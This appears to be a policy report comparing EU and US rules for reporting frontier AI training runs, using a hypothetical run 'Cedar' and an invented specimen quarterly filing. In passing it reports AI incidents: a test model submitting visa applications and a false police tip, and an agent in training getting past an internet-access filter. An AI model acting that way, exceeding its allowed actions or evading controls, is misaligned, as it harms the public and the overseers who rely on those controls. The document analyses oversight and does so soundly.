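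The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information later that month. They were dated 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties to evaluate and reduce risks.

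Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. In October, Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but said the questions were about safety and security. The Commission has not named the companies, so it is hard to tell which account is right. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

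None of these accounts mentions a question about how a training run had grown, what it cost or when it would finish. The AI Office could find out a run's compute by asking for the technical documentation, but its published priorities so far have been other matters. Its complaints channel won't help much with missing notices either. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), companies that build on a model can use the channel to report breaches of Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52.

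The Commission has taken a tougher line in public since the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted in July, sets out the procedure for some of these powers. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand as much access as the developer's own employees have, including to the model's parameters and source code. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine, but only if there appears to be both a risk of serious harm and a breach of the Act. Growth alone would not allow the Commission to do this, because a run that triples in size after its first notice doesn't breach Article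 52.

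## What have US governments asked developers to report?

The US federal government came closest to regular monitoring of training runs in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers to report every quarter. These reports would have continued for as long as a company was training above the rule's threshold, whereas a developer usually notifies the European Commission only once about each model. The rule never took effect. Later state and federal measures have focused on risks and incidents, and mostly use compute or money to decide which companies they cover.

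### The quarterly reports that Commerce proposed

In Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to collect information "on an ongoing basis" from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. These companies had to report their current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, the results of safety tests, and their protections against theft. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

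The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand reports from companies to find out whether US industry can meet national defence needs. Commerce therefore justified the reports by arguing that the military would need reliable and secure models. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so that the government could prepare for adversaries using these capabilities.

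Commerce began with a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024. A spokesperson declined to say which companies had to answer, according to Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024). In September the department proposed regular filings and published the draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have to file if it was doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

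- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming to possess a computing cluster with network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second

Network speed matters because chips must exchange results quickly to train one model together. About 101,000 Nvidia H100s working with 16-bit numbers have a combined peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations and 145 days to complete Cedar's original plan. Commerce estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

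A company would have filed by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, listing the activities it planned for the next six months. Commerce would reply with detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete any answer that Commerce found incomplete, and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

A company that had filed once and then had no run or cluster above the thresholds would still have had to confirm this by email every quarter, until it had done so for seven quarters in a row. A missing email would therefore have been a reason to call the company, unlike silence under an exception rule.

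### Cedar under the Commerce rule

Cedar's pretraining was due to start on 1 March 2027, so if the rule had been in force, the developer would have had to list the run on 15 October 2026, provided it had planned the run by then. Commerce would then have known about Cedar four and a half months before training began.

Whether Commerce would also have noticed Cedar's growth depends on what it asked. The draft rule required questions on four topics: training activities and their security, custody of the model's parameters, safety test results, and other information about safety or national security. It didn't mention cost, total compute or completion dates. But the list was a minimum, and in its other industry surveys under the same law, the department usually asks about financial performance and research spending. Commerce could probably have asked for a training budget without changing the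 rule.

In the explanation accompanying the draft, Commerce expected companies to report any "additions, updates, or changes" since their last report, or to send a simple notice that there were none. If Commerce had asked for Cedar's planned compute at the start, the developer would have reported an 8% rise on 15 April and a 20% rise on 15 July. The 8% rise would have counted because Commerce set no minimum size for reportable changes.

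The draft regulation itself is less clear. It requires the list of planned activities and answers to Commerce's follow-up questions, but has no separate duty to update earlier answers. If Commerce never asked about compute, the developer could list Cedar in the same words every quarter while the run grew tenfold.

The fixed dates also meant that a developer could have started a quickly planned run before having to report it. A company that decided on 20 April to start a run on 1 June wouldn't have had to report it until 15 July. By then, a cluster of the threshold size would already have passed 10^26 operations. The draft didn't require developers to report important changes between the quarterly dates.

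It was also vague about where a run ends. Its definition of a training run covered any process by which a model learns from data, including pretraining and fine-tuning, but it didn't require developers to add up the operations used in each stage. A company that used 0.9 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 0.3 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning could have argued that neither was a reportable run.

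### The objections and the end of the rule

Industry groups had complained when the first survey went out that government review would slow innovation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, took a milder position in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*. It agreed that data on the AI industry would help the government, but objected to the choice of threshold and the effect on open-source projects.

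Its first objection was that compute is a poor measure of risk. Some high-compute models may be harmless, while a smaller model with better performance could be more dangerous, so it wanted thresholds based on performance. Those would be better for deciding which finished models need safeguards, but they wouldn't work for a six-month look-ahead, because many of the models covered wouldn't exist yet.

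The think tank also argued that it is often unclear who owns or possesses an open-source model. Informal contributors might be unable to report on ownership and security, and a duty to do so could discourage them from taking part. This concern is reasonable for people who adapt a model after its release, but weak for the original training. At Cedar's price, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $200 million, more than a group of volunteers is likely to have.

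The Commerce Department expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. Even if the real burden had been several times higher, it would have been small compared with the cost of the training runs.

Commerce did not issue a final rule, which is when agencies normally answer public comments. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the quarterly rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the Biden order that the rule was meant to carry out the same day, in Executive Order 14148. Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later, describes the Biden order as already revoked and directs officials to review what agencies had done under it, though some accounts credit it with the revocation.

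### What California asks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or have started training one and intend to use that many. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by treating each stage as a separate run.

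Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. The main filings are:

- **At release:** every covered developer publishes a report on each new model and on each substantially modified version of an old one.
- **After an incident:** every covered developer reports a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
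- **Every year:** large developers review the published framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. They have 30 days to publish and justify any material change to it.
- **Every three months:** large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They may choose another reasonable schedule if they tell the office.

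None of these filings has to include the compute, cost or timetable of a training run. Compute and revenue only determine whether a company is covered and how much it must do. A developer comes under the law as soon as it starts a large enough run, but it doesn't have to tell California that it has started. The first document on Cedar could be the report at release on 15 December 2027, 14 months after Commerce would have learned of the run under the federal proposal.

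The quarterly summaries might mention Cedar earlier if the developer assesses the risks of using an unreleased version inside the company. But they would describe those risks and wouldn't have to give the number of operations used in training.

The rule on modified versions resembles a change threshold. A developer must publish a new report when it has "substantially modified" a model, but the law sets no percentage. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One company could count any 15% increase in training compute as substantial, while another could consider only test scores. Neither choice would help an overseer before release, because the report isn't due until the developer deploys the modified model.

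Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to a September 2026 explainer from CNA. That is 0.1% of Cedar's planned cost, so a developer may care more about its reputation than about the fine.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, explains why the law's filings focus on risk. Legislators may choose bad rules if they act before they have good evidence, but society may suffer serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies then check the companies' claims.

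According to the Carnegie report, some of the most important decisions are still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It also recommends that California improve its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI systems that can fully automate AI research. Figures on compute would make that preparation easier. If a company handed much of its research to AI systems, the change might show in its chip use well before it released a model, and California's filings don't cover chip use.

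One of the people who wrote the report now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings, and another works at Anthropic, which has to send them.

### New York and Illinois

The Carnegie report describes the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks that SB 53 inspired. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same two thresholds for coverage as SB 53, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

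An earlier version of the New York law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. A developer near that threshold would have had to keep a running total of its training costs to know whether it was covered, but it wouldn't have had to disclose the total. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed to replace the cost test with the revenue test.

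Revenue is easier to check, because companies already report it to investors or tax authorities, but it is a worse guide to training. A well-funded start-up with no sales could spend $1 billion on a run like Cedar and still face only the lighter duties.

Illinois's SB 315 is another of these laws, so a developer that works across the United States may have to report one incident to three states, with different deadlines. Companies have complained for years about this kind of duplication, which is one reason Congress is considering a single federal system.

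### Voluntary review before release

The Trump administration at first preferred voluntary arrangements. *Trump to sign order on AI oversight as security fears mount* (Freifeld, Rozen and Renshaw, May 2026) reported that the White House was preparing an order that would ask developers to give the government their models 90 days before public release. Banks and other operators of critical infrastructure would also get access before the public. The plan probably led to Executive Order 14409, issued in June.

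Under a 90-day rule, officials would learn a model's planned release date, but not when training had started or whether the run had grown. Cedar's planned release is 15 December 2027, so its developer would have to hand over the model by 16 September. Under the original plan, later training doesn't end until 31 October, so the developer would have to provide an unfinished model or, if the government insisted on the final one, delay the release until at least 29 January 2028.

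In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether the framework involves asking developers for compute estimates or dates.

On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary, one-page accord with Trump. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, it commits them to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an audit by an outside firm and a review by the board. The signatories promised only to check that their models act as intended, though an outside auditor could in principle also examine a training budget.

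### The demand for incident reports in October 2026

In mid-September, CNA found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by an AI model. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, but a company that discovered alarming behaviour in its own tests might not have to tell anyone.

The administration became stricter three weeks later. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. An Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The company had discovered the incidents in late September.

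The next day, the leaders of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, announced that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the damage. The full statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), calls the process a national security obligation and "not optional". It doesn't define an incident, name a penalty or cite a law that creates the duty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

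This is probably not a legal requirement. The force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two days later its head, Jay Clayton, gave an interview about how companies should report incidents, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) described mandatory reporting as something the force was still considering. It would be hard to identify a rule that a developer had broken by ignoring the demand, but ignoring it would be unwise because the force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official.

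A more formal system may follow. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is to build a channel for early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The force has 120 days from its first meeting, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Clayton also wants the government to stay informed about the companies' technical progress. He could ask for training plans to do this, but he hasn't announced such a request.

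The October demand covers incidents such as the false police tip, which a developer can discover and describe without referring to its training schedule. A training run that doubled in size without causing trouble wouldn't be an incident in the ordinary sense of the word.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill now before Congress would put incident reports on a firmer legal basis. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It would create three levels of duties:

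| Level | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | Also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published safety framework, annual independent audit, registration |
| Very large | Also has $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over 36 months | Ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

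The spending test comes closer to cost monitoring than anything in SB 53. A developer that spent $300 million, $340 million and $390 million in three consecutive years would pass the $1 billion threshold through gradual growth alone. The bill also counts spending the same way whether a company expenses it immediately or spreads it over several years. That removes the accounting choice that could change the cost of Cedar's chips by a third. An overseer who wanted comparable cost reports could use the same definition.

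But the bill uses spending only to assign a company to a level. A developer that has just passed $1 billion could increase its spending ninefold before reaching the next threshold, and neither threshold applies to individual runs. Cedar's $200 million overrun would affect its developer's duties only if the company's spending was already just below a threshold.

Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days in an earlier draft. The definition is broader than California's because unauthorised access to a model's parameters or loss of control would count without having to cause death or injury.

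On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access. The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report this as a loss of control. If OpenAI had noticed the incident that day, the government would have learned of it by 23 September. But the report would only have had to give the date, the reason the incident qualified, and whether it involved internal use. Unless later regulations required more, OpenAI could have left out the pause in training that followed and when it expected to resume.

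The omission matters more because the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, for 45 days at first and then for 90, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. To use that power on a training run, Commerce would need to know that the run existed and how far it had got. The bill doesn't require developers to report when a run starts or how far it has progressed. If Cedar were its developer's first large model, the bill would cover the company only after about a month of pretraining, when the run passed 10^26 operations.

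The bill would also override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and its sponsors say the affected laws include those of California, New York and Illinois. It might end California's quarterly risk summaries, depending on how courts interpret "transparency".

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united party would need 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reports to Congress might get that many votes, though he is less sure of this than of support for tighter export controls. Reports on training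 budgets aren't among the measures he lists.

### How the US measures compare

In this table, "budget growth" means a rise in the planned cost of a training run.

| Measure | Entry threshold | Regular filing | Event that triggers a filing | Must a developer report budget growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule (proposed 2024, never final) | Run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 operations per second with fast networking | Every quarter, looking six months ahead | None between quarters | No, unless Commerce asked about it |
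| SB 53, California (in force) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk summary every three months; framework review every year | Release or substantial modification; incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Similar to California's | Incident within 72 hours | No |
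| Voluntary review (as planned in May 2026) | Models that the government chooses to cover | None | 90 days before release | No |
| Super Intelligence Force demand (October 2026) | None; applies to all AI companies | None | Incident, "immediately" | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 operations; more duties at higher revenue and spending | Annual audit for large developers | Incident within 72 hours | No; total spending only sets the level of duties |

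## What do proposals for regular and change-triggered AI filings require?

The laws and bills described so far mostly concern reporting on risks and incidents. Some proposals from the second half of 2026 would also require developers to file regular figures on how they use their computing power. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, released one such proposal for federal law on 10 August, after several cyber incidents involving AI. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would bring back the quarterly filing that Commerce proposed in 2024 and add a prompt report between quarters. Both filings would cover the automation of AI research (research work that AI systems do on their own), but not the budget of a training run.

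### Quarterly filings on automated research

The blueprint would cover only developers that meet two tests. A developer must have trained a model with at least 10^26 FLOP, or have started training one that will use that much, and it must have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Cedar's developer would meet the first test on 1 March 2027, when pretraining starts. If Cedar were its first large run and it spent the $1 billion evenly over eight months, it would meet the second before the end of March.

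The spending test refers to "aggregate training", which again raises the question of what to count. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, both pass $100 million if experiments count as training, but neither does if only final runs count. Both would probably fall short of 10^26 FLOP anyway, but a larger start-up's status might depend on the definition. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) offers seven principles for standards that could settle such questions. It also suggests regulating developers or families of models, as the blueprint does, because applying the same requirements to every version may be impractical.

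Each quarter, a developer would report on four broad categories of research work, chiefly by giving the share of compute in each that went to autonomous work. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the filings to rely mainly on measures like this, which an auditor can check. Developers' own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI systems replaced, would only supplement them. That priority seems right, because clusters keep records of the jobs they run, but there is no record of the hours people would otherwise have worked.

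The filings would also describe how well people supervise the automated work, including the share of its output that a human examines. Suppose a company's AI systems produce 10,000 results in one quarter and reviewers examine 1,000 of them, or 10%. If the systems produce 50,000 results in the next quarter and reviewers still examine 1,000, the share falls to 2%, and a regulator would see that supervision had weakened. The blueprint also includes tests that are harder to quantify, such as whether people can and do step in before a result is used in further research.

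The government would keep the filings confidential, and trade secrets would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The public would get an annual report of the companies' combined figures, plus summaries for the safety, evaluation and oversight category, one of the four. If a filing raised questions, the regulator could examine the developer's internal records or send in an accredited private firm.

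A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for correcting its own errors in good faith or for a truthful disclosure alone. A budget report would need the same protection, because a company that expects trouble for admitting an overrun has a reason to delay updating its estimate.

### Automation and budgets

A regulator can learn little about the amount of compute from a percentage share. If a developer devotes 10% of its compute to autonomous research and then doubles its fleet of chips, the share can stay at 10% while the compute used for that research doubles. Cedar's growth from 5 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP might not change any of the reported shares. The regulator could solve much of this problem by asking for the total in chip-hours next to each percentage.

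Run budgets have the opposite weakness, because they could miss faster progress in the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, it found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thinks AI itself may account for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls that figure uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. If METR is right, every run at a company could stay within its budget while the models improved at nearly twice the old rate.

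*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting by AI companies on how much of their research they have automated or how much compute AI-directed experiments receive, so outsiders have no regular source for either figure.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking several metrics, including the capital share of research spending, which is the fraction spent on equipment and computing instead of people. But this fraction changes little when a budget grows. For example, if a developer spends $1 billion on computing and $250 million on research staff, its capital share is 80%. A $200 million overrun on computing would raise it to about 83%, and laying off staff could cause a similar rise. An overseer who wants to know about overruns would do better to ask developers to report them directly.

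### What counts as a material change?

The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its filing schedule on US securities law. Listed companies file an annual report (Form 10-K), a quarterly report (Form 10-Q), and a Form 8-K within four business days of certain important events. The blueprint adapts the 10-Q and the 8-K. Its version of the 8-K, a material-change filing also due within four business days, would describe a material gain in research automation and any safeguards that the gain had activated under the developer's own safety framework.

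Whether an event is "material" is a judgement, with no fixed percentage threshold. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) explains that some events, such as bankruptcy, require an 8-K automatically, while others require one only if the company judges them material. The courts treat information as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would find it important. For events that may or may not happen, the courts weigh both the probability of the event and the size of its effect.

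A test in words, such as whether a change is "material", can produce an earlier warning than a percentage threshold. Suppose Cedar's developer discovers a fault in May that has a one-in-three chance of forcing a restart, at an extra cost of $400 million. The official estimate may not change until engineers know more, so until then the fault would not trigger a filing under a 15% threshold. But the expected extra cost is already about $133 million, and a cautious lawyer might call that material. A test in words can also cover events for which nobody thought to set a number.

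The best evidence for regular and change-triggered filings comes from the 2023 rule that made listed companies report material cyber incidents and describe in each annual report how they manage cyber risks. Strauss and colleagues think that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, has worked. Companies disclose incidents sooner and in a more comparable form, and seem to devote more resources to the problem. Earlier guidance had prepared companies for the rule, so an AI regulator starting without such guidance should expect more difficulty in the first few years.

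The record on AI is much weaker. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned business matters, such as licences, computing contracts and financial results, and hardly any concerned risks. This is partly because the 8-K has no item for AI incidents, which the same policy brief proposes adding. But the filings also show that companies tend to report business matters rather than risks when they decide for themselves what matters.

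Regular filings can also contain boilerplate. More than half of Fortune 500 companies named AI as a risk factor in their 2024 annual reports, and an academic study of such disclosures found stock language. The blueprint's quarterly filing requires numbers, which makes it harder to fill with stock phrases.

An investor's idea of importance would also suit an AI overseer badly. Investors in a company as large as Anthropic might reasonably ignore Cedar's $200 million overrun, but the same overrun could threaten a start-up with no other project. The resulting model is equally large in both cases, and a safety overseer has equal reason to be interested. The blueprint leaves measurement rules and deadlines to the regulator, which could presumably define "material" to suit its own needs and use a percentage where one makes sense.

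The blueprint also needs to clarify when the four-day period starts. Its main text counts from the discovery of a material shift, but its table of filings counts from the change itself. Under the cyber rule, the period starts when the company decides that an incident is material. These dates may be days apart for a break-in, but when automation spreads through a company over a year, the change may not happen on any particular day, and each manager can honestly believe that the latest step was minor.

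The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would apply a similar qualitative test. It would require a company to report on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The requirement would apply even if the company never released the model, but the company would have to decide what "materially" meant.

### Mandatory and private, or voluntary and public?

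IFP, a Washington think tank, wants AI companies to publish much of the same information. In August 2026 it asked them to disclose how they divide their compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, other later training, research outside training, and serving customers. It also wants each company to break down its progress in "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in methods. Outsiders could then tell how much of a new model's gain came from a bigger run and how much from better algorithms.

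But IFP opposes making these disclosures compulsory. It would limit legal requirements for public disclosure to how companies manage risks, and rely on employees and industry bodies to persuade companies to publish the rest. It considers the commercial risk manageable because leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the technical figures already.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that disclosure must be mandatory and uniform because the evidence comes from internal systems that companies have an incentive to keep private. This is the stronger position for monitoring over time, because a company that published its breakdown only when the figures looked good would leave gaps in the quarters that matter, and breakdowns in different formats would be hard to compare. If the breakdowns were confidential, outside researchers couldn't look for errors that the regulator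 had missed.

The group returned to the subject in October with a framework that would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 26 October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. That is also the purpose of the August filings, and it doesn't extend to the cost or schedule of a run. The timing was good because Trump's Super Intelligence Force had just set up a committee on reporting and response, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

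### A log of every chip-hour

Dean and Larsen proposed on 17 November 2026 that each company publish a full periodic report, perhaps every two weeks, showing where all of its computing goes. No change threshold would apply. The reports are meant to let the world check whether companies have slowed down their work on more capable AI.

The company first logs every job on its chips, with the job's chip-hours and time window. For a research job, the company also records the person responsible, the code and datasets, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For a model serving customers, it records the number of tokens and whether the output is later used for training.

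The company then converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. One sample entry lists a research job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. If each GB200 counted as 2.5 H100s (an assumed ratio), the job would count as 240,000 H100-hours. At a ratio of 2.0, it would count as 192,000, so a company could make its compute appear to fall by 20% just by revising the ratio. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

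Next, people and AI tools sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. Work that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The paper says this line is hard to draw, but that the exact definition matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt category for work that makes models much more capable.

The sample disclosure gives only percentages. The right-hand column below converts them to chip-hours for an invented company with the equivalent of 400,000 H100s, or about 134 million available chip-hours in two weeks.

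| Use of compute | Share in the sample | H100-hours in two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% | 86.0 million |
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% | 25.5 million |
| Serving customers, output later used for training | 2% | 2.7 million |
| Idle chips | 7% | 9.4 million |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 5.4 million |
| Other research and development | 4% | 5.4 million |

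The 2% of output that returns to training helps improve models, so it counts as capabilities work, which takes 66% of the compute in total. In a second sample, for a company that has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

Percentages can mislead here as well. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.4-fold in 2025. A company that grew that fast while cutting the share of computing it used for capabilities work from 66% to 20% would still use a third more computing for that work than before. A disclosure meant to show a slowdown therefore needs to include total computing as well as the percentages.

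If the invented company were Cedar's developer, the published report would not show the run's growth. Cedar's original plan needed 351 million chip-hours over eight months, or about 20 million in an average fortnight, which is 15% of the company's compute. After the run grew by 20% and took a month longer, it would use about 21 million chip-hours a fortnight, or 16%. All of this use is part of the 64%, and if the company took the extra chips from other experiments, the published share wouldn't change.

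An auditor could find the growth in the internal log, but entries for research jobs have no field for a model or run, so the auditor would have to reconstruct Cedar's use from its code, its datasets and the links between jobs. Adding a run name to each entry would be an easy improvement. If someone had requested a plan, the auditor could then compare it with actual use.

In the fortnightly report, besides giving the shares, the company would explain its method, estimate its error rate, list discrepancies that its auditor couldn't resolve, and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the exempt research category. Larger projects would be more likely to be chosen. With 30 independent draws, a mislabelled project that used 10% of the category's compute would have a 96% chance of being chosen at least once, and one that used 1% would have a 26% chance.

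Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. They want to move it soon to a channel with real liability, such as financial filings or a specific regulation. They expect the move to make chief executives and boards check their figures more carefully, to avoid accidentally signing a false statement.

### Triggers that developers set for themselves

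Developers have used their own change thresholds to decide when to retest a model. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

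Doubling both the number of operations and the efficiency of the algorithms quadruples effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer on that trend passes a fourfold trigger after about six months and a sixfold trigger after about eight. The three-month interval would therefore usually have ended before either trigger was reached.

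These limits were far too wide to monitor a budget. If the last model Cedar's developer tested had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and equally good methods, the fourfold trigger would be 8 × 10^26 FLOP, and Cedar could grow by almost 60% over its original baseline without reaching it. Crossing the trigger led to tests inside the company, which had no duty to tell a government that the run had grown.

Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since dropped their compute multiples. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in its 2024 revision but extended the interval to six months. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Google DeepMind replaced its two numerical triggers in 2025 with tests that rely on judgement, such as whether a new version has a material increase in performance. One likely reason for dropping the multiples is that effective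 compute became hard to measure once more of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining.

Outsiders can dispute whether a company has crossed a threshold defined in words, as Anthropic's policy shows. One of its thresholds concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had apparently crossed it already. A numerical threshold might not have settled the matter either. METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, so the true value could be above or below a threshold set at a doubling.

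The cost of a training run is much easier to measure than the speed of progress, because a developer knows its chip-hours and its bills. A percentage change in the budget can therefore trigger a filing, even if the trigger for research automation has to be a matter of judgement.

### A specimen report for one run

None of these proposals requires a cost and schedule report on a single training run. The example below is a report that Cedar's developer might file for the second quarter of 2027. All its figures are invented.

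Like the Pentagon's annual reports, the filing shows the original estimate beside the current one. It states the time left for final tests, so readers don't have to calculate it from the dates. It also lists the cause of each change in cost, to distinguish a bigger run from a more expensive one.

**ILLUSTRATION: Quarterly report on training run Cedar, 1 July 2027**

The developer filed an exception report on 14 June, when the estimated cost passed 115% of the original baseline. The overseer has not approved a new baseline.

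| Cost and compute | Original baseline, 1 January | Previous report, 1 April | Current estimate, 1 July | Change from original | Used by 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1.00 billion | $1.08 billion | $1.20 billion | +20% | $0.72 billion |
| Pretraining (FLOP) | 4.5 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 | +20% | 3.6 × 10^26 |
| Later training (FLOP) | 0.5 × 10^26 | 0.5 × 10^26 | 0.6 × 10^26 | +20% | 0 |
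| Total compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 | +20% | 3.6 × 10^26 |

| Milestone | Original baseline | Previous report | Current estimate | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March (actual) | None |
| Pretraining ends | 31 July | 15 August | 31 August | 31 days later |
| Later training ends | 31 October | 15 November | 30 November | 30 days later |
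| Release | 15 December | 15 December | 15 December | None |
| Time for final tests | 45 days | 30 days | 15 days | 30 days shorter |

| Reason for change | Cost | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training plan, approved in March | +$80 million | +0.4 × 10^26 |
| Larger training plan, approved in June | +$120 million | +0.6 × 10^26 |
| Chip prices or utilisation | None | None |
| Failed or repeated work | None | None |
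| Change in counting rules | None | None |

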